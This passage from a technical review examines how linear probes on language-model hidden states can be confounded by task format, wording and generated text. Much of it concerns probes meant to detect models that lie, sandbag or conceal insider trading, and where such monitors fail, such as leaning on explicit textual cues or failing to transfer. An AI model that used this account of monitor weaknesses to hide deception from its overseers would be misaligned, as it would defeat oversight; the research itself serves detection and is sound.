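Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case of the same problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction (inferring what must follow), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation) differently. They used 250 problems of each kind, and took all the problems of each kind from a single benchmark.

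At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels divide the problems identically.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They fitted a regression that predicted each hidden state from the problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from each hidden state and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

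The conclusion doesn't follow from this test. Subtracting whatever the source predicts makes the average hidden state nearly the same for every source, and therefore for every kind of reasoning. By the theorem behind LEACE, accuracy would then have fallen to about a third even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. The two-feature model gives the same result, since with p = 1 a hidden state is

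h = y(a·u + b·v)

and subtracting everything that c predicts removes both features. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal. They leave for future work a version that controls only for the number of options and the length of the response.

The probe was still almost perfect with only the two benchmarks that offer four options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. Differences in subject, vocabulary or reasoning could account for the rest. They also report that the number of options alone predicts the kind of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, which is chance. The accuracy should be 66.7%, because two options always indicate abduction, and with four options a guess between the other two kinds is right half the time.

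The researchers also steered the model between kinds of reasoning. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 problems. The study makes a good case that its design, which is common, can't separate the kind of reasoning from the source, but it doesn't establish which one the probe detected. Finding out would take several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning, or several kinds of reasoning within one benchmark.

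### What a text-only baseline measures

A text-only baseline estimates how well the text alone predicts the labels. The researcher trains a classifier on the same texts and labels as the probe, but with features that don't come from the model under study. The simplest features are a bag of words, which counts each word and ignores order. TF-IDF gives less weight to words that appear in many texts, and n-grams count short sequences of words as well as single words. Some researchers also use sentence embeddings, where a separate network turns each text into one vector.

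These baselines do much better on some properties than on others. Toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards tend to contain distinctive vocabulary, and in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF detected them with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. For sentiment, a method based on hidden states beat TF-IDF by 13 points. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for different operations in models' written reasoning. The probes beat the best text-only baseline overall in all three models, but the baseline did slightly better at detecting steps that break a problem into parts, because those steps use stock phrases.

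If a text-only baseline matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond wording. If the probe does better, a linear classifier can read something from the hidden states that the baseline couldn't extract from the text. That could be the target property or a correlate too complex for the baseline.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed four models for a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational questions into six levels of difficulty, from remembering a fact to creating something new. They combined two datasets into 1,128 questions, with 188 at each level. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF, 62% for sentence embeddings and 16.7% for chance. Most of the probes' errors were between neighbouring levels, while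 the baselines' errors were more scattered. Raimondi and Gabbrielli took this as evidence that the models encode something about difficulty that the wording alone doesn't explain.

### Why beating a baseline is not enough

The 17-point gap could also reflect the weakness of TF-IDF. Each classifier learned from about 940 questions averaging 13 words. TF-IDF treats "design" and "devise" as unrelated, and it learns nothing about verbs missing from its training data. A language model has learned from far more text that the two verbs are similar. Questions at different levels tend to use different verbs, such as "list" for remembering and "justify" for evaluating, so a probe that relied only on the verb could still beat TF-IDF by a wide margin. Sentence embeddings can recognise synonyms, but they may emphasise a question's topic over how it is asked.

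Some other results are also consistent with the probes reading phrasing. The probes reached 90% accuracy by layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is early for an abstract judgement of difficulty. They also confused "apply" with "create", which aren't neighbouring levels, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both often use commands. The researchers found no significant difference in question length between levels, but the p-value was 0.053, so length could still have contributed a little. They accept that patterns in phrasing may explain part of the probes' success.

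A baseline's strength also depends on how many labels it is trained on. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a TF-IDF baseline's AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 would look clearly better than the first baseline and about equal to the second.

More labels don't help if the baseline can't represent the pattern. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence so that only the combination revealed the answer. For example, A with B meant "follows", and A with F meant "contradicts". A classifier given only one sentence couldn't use the code, while one given both could get every answer right from the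 code words alone. Word counts over both sentences would fail too, because every code word appears equally often with every answer.

They found a milder version of this in the original data. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, although the noun looks useless to a human reader. For instance, "camera" helped to identify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, since people in the dataset often smile at cameras. A researcher who relied on the first baseline would have missed this shortcut and counted the extra 4.5 points as understanding.

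Researchers can go beyond baselines by testing probes on text whose obvious cues are misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs computation, and whether it would change something in the world. On ordinary requests, probes on four models got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for text-only baselines. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live data, but the request already contains the number it asks for.

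On these requests, the probes scored 58.2% to 62.3% and the baselines 35.9% to 38.6%. The probes' lead grew, which is good evidence that they use more than the cues that misled the baselines. But their scores also fell by more than 30 points, so some of their success on ordinary requests probably came from similar cues. Accuracy varied a lot among the three properties. On requests designed to mislead about a single property, the Llama 3.1 8B probe was right 97.3% of the time when that property was changing the world, but only 67.1% when it was computation, where guessing would score 50%. Choo and colleagues say their design can't rule out every shortcut based on style.

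Researchers can also compare the probe with several baselines and report only its margin over the best one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) did this for probes that predict how a model will respond to a factual question. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything that could reveal the outcome. The four baselines used the question's words, numeric features of its text, its subject area and its expected difficulty.

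Kazei's questions also address a common confound. Many datasets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model mostly gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting whether a question is about a recent event, which a year in the question can reveal. Kazei added obscure questions about earlier events, and Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of them wrong.

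The probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be correct only 2.4 points better than the best baseline over all questions, and 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. Both differences were within the variation between test folds. When distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, the probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which was again within the variation. However, the probe for correctness on Llama beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two other sets of questions. A small positive margin means little here, because each probe's score is the best of many layers and the baseline's is the best of only four.

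Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide information that the hidden states contain. Suppose that 90% of words can have only one part of speech, and the rest can have either of two. A baseline that uses the words but not their context gets the first group right and guesses on the second, so it scores 95%. Suppose also that a hidden state identifies the part of speech of ambiguous words but contains nothing about the others. If the two labels are equally likely, a probe on that hidden state gets the ambiguous words right and guesses on the rest, so it scores 10% + 45% = 55%. Subtraction gives −40 points, even though the hidden state contains the information that the baseline lacks.

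Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both sets of features. With B for the baseline features, they measure

performance on [B; h] − performance on [B; 0]

where the zeros stand in for the missing hidden state. In the example, a probe with both sets of features scores 100%, so the hidden state adds 5 points. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the language model RoBERTa, with its word embeddings as the baseline, information about part of speech lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. The later layers had lost mainly what the word embeddings already provided.

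Conditional probing controls only for the features the researcher puts in the baseline, B. In the two-feature model with p = 0.9, a baseline that can't detect c scores 50%. Adding the hidden state raises the difference-of-means probe's accuracy by 40 points, whether a is 1 or 0.

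## What goes wrong when the model writes different text in each condition?

Many studies of deception give a model two instructions, such as "answer honestly" and "lie", and let it write its own responses. They then train a probe on the hidden states at the response tokens. The question and the model are the same in both conditions, but the responses contain different words, so the hidden states would differ even if the instruction had no other influence on them. This is a generation difference, meaning a difference in hidden states caused by the model writing different text.

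### Two routes to a hidden state

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. When told to be honest, it writes "The capital is Canberra." When told to lie, it writes "The capital is Sydney." The hidden state at the final full stop can depend on the instruction in two ways.

Attention can carry information directly from the instruction to every later token, and would do so even if the model wrote the same sentence in both conditions. The instruction also changes which words the model writes, and those words become part of the input for every later token. A model that has processed "The capital is Sydney" may represent the sentence as false whether it wrote the sentence as a lie, wrote it by mistake, or received it in a user's message.

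Even phrases with no relevant content can change a model's hidden states. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) inserted "let me recall" into the output of a model that was not writing out its reasoning. The model's hidden states shifted towards a reference representation before the text contained anything relevant to the prompt. If one condition makes a model write such phrases more often, a probe could separate the conditions by detecting the phrases' effects.

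The words carry information about the model that wrote them, because its hidden states determine the probability of each next word. A lie in the text therefore partly reflects the state that produced it. But anything else that processes the text, including another model, has access to the same information. If a probe depends only on the words, its success is not evidence that the model separately represents an intention to lie.

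### Splitting the difference between conditions

A little algebra separates the two routes. Let h(z, T) be the probe's score, a single number, when the model processes text T under condition z. Condition 1 is the instruction to lie and condition 0 is the instruction to be honest. T₁ and T₀ are the texts that the model wrote under those conditions. There are four possible combinations, with invented scores here:

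| | Text written under the instruction to lie (T₁) | Text written under the instruction to be honest (T₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Processed under the instruction to lie | 5 | 1.5 |
| Processed under the instruction to be honest | 4.2 | 1 |

The usual experiment measures only h(1, T₁) and h(0, T₀), in which each text appears with the instruction that produced it. Their difference is 5 − 1 = 4. Adding and subtracting h(0, T₁) splits this total in two:

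h(1, T₁) − h(0, T₀) = [h(1, T₁) − h(0, T₁)] + [h(0, T₁) − h(0, T₀)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, where the condition changes and the text stays the same, and it equals 5 − 4.2 = 0.8. The second is the text effect, where the text changes and the condition stays the same, and it equals 4.2 − 1 = 3.2. The text therefore accounts for four fifths of the total difference of 4.

The same total can also be split by measuring the direct effect on the honest text:

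h(1, T₁) − h(0, T₀) = [h(1, T₀) − h(0, T₀)] + [h(1, T₁) − h(1, T₀)]

Now the direct effect is 0.5 and the text effect is 3.5. The order matters because the instruction adds 0.8 to the score on one text and 0.5 on the other. This could happen if an instruction to lie affects how a model processes a false sentence more than how it processes a true one. If h(1, T₀) were 1.8 instead of 1.5, the instruction would add 0.8 on both texts, and both orders would give a direct effect of 0.8 and a text effect of 3.2.

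Statisticians know this as mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an exposure into a part that passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator) and a part that does not. Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator*, define both ways of splitting the total and trace the difference between them to an interaction between exposure and mediator. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for that interaction. Applied to the example, it is

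h(1, T₁) − h(0, T₁) − h(1, T₀) + h(0, T₀) = 5 − 4.2 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.3

A researcher can then report the total as a direct effect of 0.5, a text effect of 3.2 and an interaction of 0.3. Neither two-part split is more correct than the other, so a researcher who reports only one should say which text they used to measure the direct effect.

One part of this analysis is much easier with language models than in medicine. Rijnhart and colleagues use the example of a school programme that may reduce smoking by changing teenagers' intention to smoke. No one can observe a teenager who attended the programme but has the intention he would have had without it, so researchers have to estimate that outcome under assumptions about confounding. But a researcher can run a language model on T₁ with the other instruction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this kind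 of comparison by running identical response tokens under two system prompts, so the difference can't come from the response text.

The gap between the average scores splits into a text effect and a direct effect, but the AUROC doesn't split the same way. Suppose the scores in each set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The full gap of 4 then gives an AUROC of 0.998. The text effect of 3.2 would give 0.988 by itself, and the direct effect of 0.8 would give only 0.714. Removing the direct effect would therefore lower the AUROC by only 0.01, so we can infer almost nothing about the size of that effect from an AUROC close to 1.

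### What differs between the responses

Length is the easiest difference to measure. A model might explain a true answer at length and give a false one in a few words, or it might add detail to make a lie convincing. Prompts can also differ in length, and controlling for length can change a result. *Rift* (2026) tested whether deception probes transfer across languages and model families. When lengths were strictly matched, the probes still transferred between languages, but transfer between model families was more fragile.

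Vocabulary can differ even when nobody intended it to. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) gave GPT-2 15 prompts of each of three kinds: nearly empty ones, such as "It is"; ambiguous ones, such as "The bank announced record levels of"; and ones that combined obscure technical terms. GPT-2 wrote 60 tokens after each prompt.

Korun first looked only at the embeddings of the tokens that GPT-2 wrote. A token's embedding is the same in every context, so it contains no information about the model's state beyond its choice of token. The embedding vectors were longest after the obscure prompts in all 20 repetitions, and the difference from the ambiguous prompts was statistically significant in 18. Korun's explanation is that obscure prompts lead to rarer words. The last layer's hidden state vectors were instead shortest after the obscure prompts in 19 of 20 repetitions, but the difference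 from either other group was significant in at most 4. The clearest difference between the conditions was therefore in the words GPT-2 chose.

The same experiment shows how generated text can make a significance test misleading. The 900 tokens in each group came from only 15 responses, and tokens in the same response tend to resemble each other. Treating the tokens as independent inflated the apparent effects by a factor of 4 to 16. Some measures that looked highly significant when Korun counted each token as a sample showed almost no effect when he counted each prompt instead.

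Correctness often differs between conditions too, and incorrect answers may look different from correct ones. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of logic problems, then trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict which conclusions were correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

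| How the answers received their labels | Ten features of the answer | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with expected keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two language-model judges, strict standard, 4B model | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two language-model judges, lenient standard, 4B model | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The figures are AUROCs. Combining the two sources of information did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could recognise many failures without assessing the logic. The keyword labels made this problem worse because they depended partly on the answer's appearance, so anything correlated with appearance could predict them.

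Villuri and colleagues don't conclude that the hidden states contain nothing else. In another experiment, they showed models a finished conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. Even with identical answers, a probe of the model's hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

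This design removes differences in the response but not in the input. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, because many invalid conclusions were implausible by themselves. The best evidence that the model compared the conclusion with the premises comes from invalid conclusions that used the same words but swapped the roles of two things. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, even though the model's answers never reflected the comparison.

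### Revealing words in the transcript

A model may also write its reasoning before it answers. If that reasoning includes "I should pick a wrong option here", a probe can detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from the sentence itself. It may be able to detect sandbagging just as well from the system prompt.

Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025), in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence*, tested how much probes depend on text that gives the behaviour away in transcripts of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When they filtered those tokens out of the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.30, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. Probes scored 0.57 on both the sandbagging model and the biased model, compared with 0.94 and 0.74 respectively on unfiltered transcripts.

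These drops are good evidence that the probes relied heavily on explicit statements. They don't measure the effect of the text alone, because deleting a system prompt also removes the instruction's direct effect on the hidden states. Training a model to behave differently also changes its hidden states, which may make probing harder for reasons unrelated to the text. Still, 0.57 is close to chance, and a monitor matters most when a model doesn't say what it is doing.

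### Deception in responses from a 70B model

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested deception probes on responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In some, the model played a character with a reason to lie. In others, it could conceal insider trading or deliberately do badly on a test. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

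These are strong results for a detector, and the text came from the model under study, as it would in real use. But each score reflects the total difference between honest and deceptive responses, which combines the direct effect of deception with the effect of whatever the model wrote differently when it was deceptive.

Five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, have also processed the released responses. They hadn't written the responses and had no part in any decision to deceive, yet linear probes on their hidden states reached an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. On the sandbagging data, the probes scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for every model.

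High scores on these datasets therefore don't require access to the internal states of the model that lied. The sandbagging questions come from two collections, one of general knowledge and one of hazardous knowledge, and the model mostly underperformed on the second. Predicting sandbagging only from which collection a question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946. The 70B probes may still have used something internal to the 70B model, since they were different probes on different hidden states, but their AUROC can't show that they did.

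The small models did far worse when the training and test data came from different datasets. Across 30 such tests, the average AUROC was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. In the two-feature model from the previous section, this happens when a correlate is positively correlated with the target property in one dataset and negatively correlated with it in the other. The role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions, so many features could be that correlate.

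A probe's results also depend on which token positions it averages over. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, probes trained on role-play were tested on 912 sandbagging responses, first unchanged and then with each response replaced by a fixed sentence stating only the chosen answer.

| Positions averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

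The same edit raised the AUROC by 0.207 with one choice of tokens and lowered it by 0.192 with the other. Averaging over the whole response includes the reasoning, the formatting and the answer in proportion to their length. Using only the last four tokens gives much more weight to how the response ends. The edit removed the original reasoning along with the format, so it isn't possible to tell from these numbers which of the two caused the reversed rankings.

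### Detecting the instruction to lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied four models from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, the models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for the truth and once with a prompt asking for a false answer. Probes on the last token of the response reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 in all four models.

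In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction. If the probe detected successful lies, it should have done worse on these examples. But in the 4B model, it scored 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it hadn't. In the 27B model, the scores were 1.000 and 0.998.

The probe therefore can't have relied mainly on the false answers. Kumar concludes that it detects the "deceptive prompt regime", which could mean an intention to deceive or merely the presence of a certain kind of instruction. The probe could also be detecting style, since a model told to lie might write a correct answer more hesitantly. Kumar acknowledges that a probe can learn any stylistic difference the prompts cause.

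A text-only TF-IDF baseline scored about 0.56 on the 1B model's responses and 0.48 on the 27B model's, far below the probes. This is some evidence that simple differences in wording don't explain the probes' scores. But word counts can't be used to tell that "Sydney" is a wrong answer, so the effect of the text can be much larger than this baseline suggests. The dataset's design may also have lowered the baseline's score. If a question's honest answer was in the training set and its deceptive answer was in the test set, the words they shared would have pushed the classifier towards the wrong label.

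Kumar had the models respond in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, academic and sarcastic. Probes trained only on ordinary responses were much less accurate on these responses, and those for the 27B model fell to chance. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four recovered to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

This shows that the original failure came largely from narrow training data, and that the hidden states contain a signal that persists across styles. But each deceptive response followed an instruction to deceive, so a probe could work in every style by detecting that instruction. Training on more varied text can make a probe less dependent on particular words without making it detect lies.

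Kumar's tests across datasets are less encouraging. Besides the instructed lies, the datasets included role-play scenarios and examples from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → instructed lies | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
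| Instructed lies → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |

The best layer differs between datasets, which could explain some failures to transfer. Kumar checked this in the two largest models by retraining the probes at the best layer for the test data. Average transfer fell by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model. He concludes that the models represent different kinds of deception in different directions, and do so more as they get larger.

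That explanation is possible, but the datasets differ in the kind of text they contain as well as the kind of lie. Probes that mostly detect how deceptive and honest responses differ within one dataset would fail in the same way. The design can't separate the two explanations, as with Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning benchmarks.

### Lies that models produced themselves

Detectors might also transfer poorly because they were trained on text that the model under study did not write. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, in 12 settings designed to make models lie. In some of these settings, the model represented a client with something to hide or faced shutdown if it played chess too well.

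To separate lies from mistakes, they first asked the model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure. If the new answer contradicted the first, they used GPT-5, which was given the correct answer, to classify whether the new answer was a lie. This step changed about a quarter of the original labels.

Rather than using linear probes, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a response was a lie. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the original model. Neither more training nor more varied data closed this gap.

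Training a detector on a model's own lies was therefore not enough to make it work reliably in other settings. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII art worked well on deliberately bad chess, and both settings involve a claimed lack of ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the category of lie did. The detectors may have relied on the text effect. When a model writes its own lies, the data contain both the direct effect and the text effect, so a detector can succeed in training by learning the text effect.

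The labels could also be wrong. A model playing a company spokesman might adopt different beliefs for the role, and then contradicting its neutral answer wouldn't be lying. Some sycophantic answers may be automatic agreement with no intent to mislead. A detector trained on such examples would correctly learn to recognise role-play or agreement, because the examples would have no property in common.

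Detection from the transcript sometimes worked very well without any training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about its own lies. Models of all sizes did better when the question described the liar as another AI. This suggests that much of the usable evidence was in the conversation, though the new wording may also have made models more likely to admit a lie. Hopkins and colleagues say methods based on internal representations might generalise better, but their study doesn't show how linear probes would have done on the same data.

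### When the text is legitimate evidence

Differences in the generated text are a confound only if the goal is to learn about the model's internal state. There is no reason to exclude them from a detector meant to catch bad outputs.

Hallucination (fabricated or false content) is the clearest case. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

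They then tested detectors for five models, again using LoRA, on text that the other models had written. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the detector model's own text. Most of the information the detectors needed was therefore available to any capable model that processed the words. The remaining difference might reflect information specific to the model that wrote the text, or the detector model's unfamiliarity with the writing.

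Other detectors take advantage of this. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, run finished text through a small open model and use its activations to find hallucinations. The text can come from a closed model such as GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders can't access. Across seven models that differed in size by a factor of 18, AUROC varied by only 2.3 points. *Grounding Probes* (2026) similarly applies one probe to responses from six models. Combined with a second detector, the probe scored between 0.858 and 0.934 on each model's responses, although the training data included text from all six.

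None of these systems needs information about what the model represented as it wrote. A fabricated citation is equally harmful whether or not the model represented it as false. Even if all the evidence is in the text, probing the model's hidden states also has a practical advantage, because the model has already computed them.

The argument is weaker for deception. A monitor that depends on the text can detect a lie that it can identify as false or that resembles earlier lies. It has much less evidence when the model has information that the monitor lacks, or when an honest model would have written the same words. Obeso and colleagues found a mild version of this limit: their detectors did worse on text from larger models, possibly because those models contain knowledge that a smaller one can't verify. Such cases are a main reason to examine a model's internals, and a probe's success on text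 with obvious differences is poor evidence that it would handle them.

### Restricting a probe to what transfers

A deception probe can transfer poorly even when the hidden states contain a shared signal. As in the two-feature model, the probe may put too much weight on a correlate of the target.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. One of these, Confirm, left little room for improvement because an ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

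Yoo and Skapars first found the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, the perpendicular directions along which its hidden states vary most. Probes trained on the test datasets scored 0.869 or higher using only these components, so the components contained the information the probes needed. They then searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained only on role-play would also work well on the test datasets. At each step, they added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. They ended up with 8 to 15 components.

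This search shows what is possible, but it can't be used on new data without labels from that data. The second method didn't need those labels. For each component, a language model examined the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how well it should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top observed rating in two separate runs.

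| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider trading, Report dataset | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden-state entries | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading data and 25% on sandbagging. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer components. Yoo and Skapars also tried the components that the ordinary probe weighted most, and these transferred no better than the full hidden states. They suggest that the ordinary probe relied on surface features of the role-play dataset, while the better components represented similar contrasts more abstractly.

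The starting point for sandbagging was 0.606, whereas the test on smaller models described above gave 0.157 for the same model and the same pair of datasets. That test used an earlier layer and prepared the hidden states differently, so even the direction of a transfer result can depend on choices that have nothing to do with deception.

The training instructions also affect what a probe learns. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, found that probes trained on contrasting instructions can pick up spurious correlations and flag honest responses as deceptive. Aiming the instructions at specific kinds of deception improved the results.

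These methods can make a probe more useful, but they don't show whether its signal comes from the generated text. Lies in two datasets might share a defensive tone or a lack of detail, and a component that represents that tone would transfer between them. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether removing their chosen components changes the model's behaviour. Their tests, like most of those above, also never use the same response under both conditions.

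## What does subtracting matched pairs remove?

Many researchers try to remove correlates by building their data in pairs. A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in the target property and match in everything else, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one input's hidden state from the other's gives a paired difference, and anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out.

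The logic comes from matched-pairs experiments. To test a cholesterol drug, doctors can measure each patient before and after treatment. Age and diet affect both measurements, so their effects largely cancel when one measurement is subtracted from the other. Linguists use minimal pairs for a similar purpose. "Let" and "lit" differ only in their vowel and have different meanings, which is evidence that the two vowels are separate sounds in English.

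Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and checked whether language models gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so it's hard to choose a threshold that separates acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. These factors are nearly equal within a pair. GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability in 81.5% of pairs, while individual people chose it in 88.6%. A drawback of this control is that sentences made from templates often have little structural variety and implausible meanings, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out.

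### What cancels and what stays

In the two-feature model with a = 1 and b = 3, a hidden state is y·u + 3c·v, where y is the target property and c is the nuisance feature. If both members of a pair have the same c, the paired difference is

(u + 3c·v) − (−u + 3c·v) = 2u

The nuisance disappears, although it was three times as strong as the target. Now suppose that c changes with y in every pair, as it would if every true statement were longer than its false partner:

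(u + 3v) − (−u − 3v) = 2u + 6v

After subtraction, the nuisance is still three times as strong as the target, so subtracting has not helped. Pairs of honest and deceptive responses to the same question have this problem. Subtraction removes the effect of the question, but the wording changes with the instruction, so the effect of the text stays in the difference unless the researcher holds the text fixed.

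Subtraction adds nothing to the average direction by itself. With n pairs,

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁻ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The average paired difference is therefore the difference-of-means direction, as Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*. Subtracting an unrelated false statement from each true one would give the same average, as long as every statement was used once.

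The control comes from how the researcher builds the pairs. If the members of each pair share c, every value of c is equally common in both classes, which corresponds to p = 0.5 in the two-feature model. An unpaired dataset with the same balance would give the same direction. But without pairs, researchers have to know which features to balance. Pairs balance every feature that both members share, including features nobody thought to measure.

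Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, trained difference-of-means probes on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models and checked whether their sentence pairs matched. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", so a probe on the token just before it should fail unless the pairs differ in something besides grammaticality. Accuracy at that position ranged from 2.62 points below to 1.65 points above that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

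The choice of partner also determines which property the difference represents. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues give the example of "This film is wonderful", which a researcher could pair with "This film is awful" to contrast opposite opinions, or with "This film lasts two hours" to contrast an opinion with no opinion.

Even a one-word change can alter more than the researcher intended. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the hidden states at the end of "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, and converts the result into scores for words in the vocabulary. Hot minus cold gives words about food, and cold minus hot gives words about animals, so a researcher looking for a temperature direction would have found something else. The paper recommends comparing the target with several partners, each with different incidental differences from it, and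 averaging the results.

### What depends on who is paired with whom

The average ignores the pairing, but principal components and classifiers computed from the differences do not. The four hidden states from the first worked example show this. The positive states were (3,1) and (2,2), and the negative ones were (1,1) and (0,2). There are two ways to pair them:

| | Pairs that match in the second entry | Pairs that do not |
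|---|---|---|
| Pairs | (3,1) with (1,1); (2,2) with (0,2) | (3,1) with (0,2); (2,2) with (1,1) |
| Paired differences | (2,0) and (2,0) | (3,−1) and (1,1) |
| Average difference | (2,0) | (2,0) |
| First principal component of the differences | undefined | (1,−1) |
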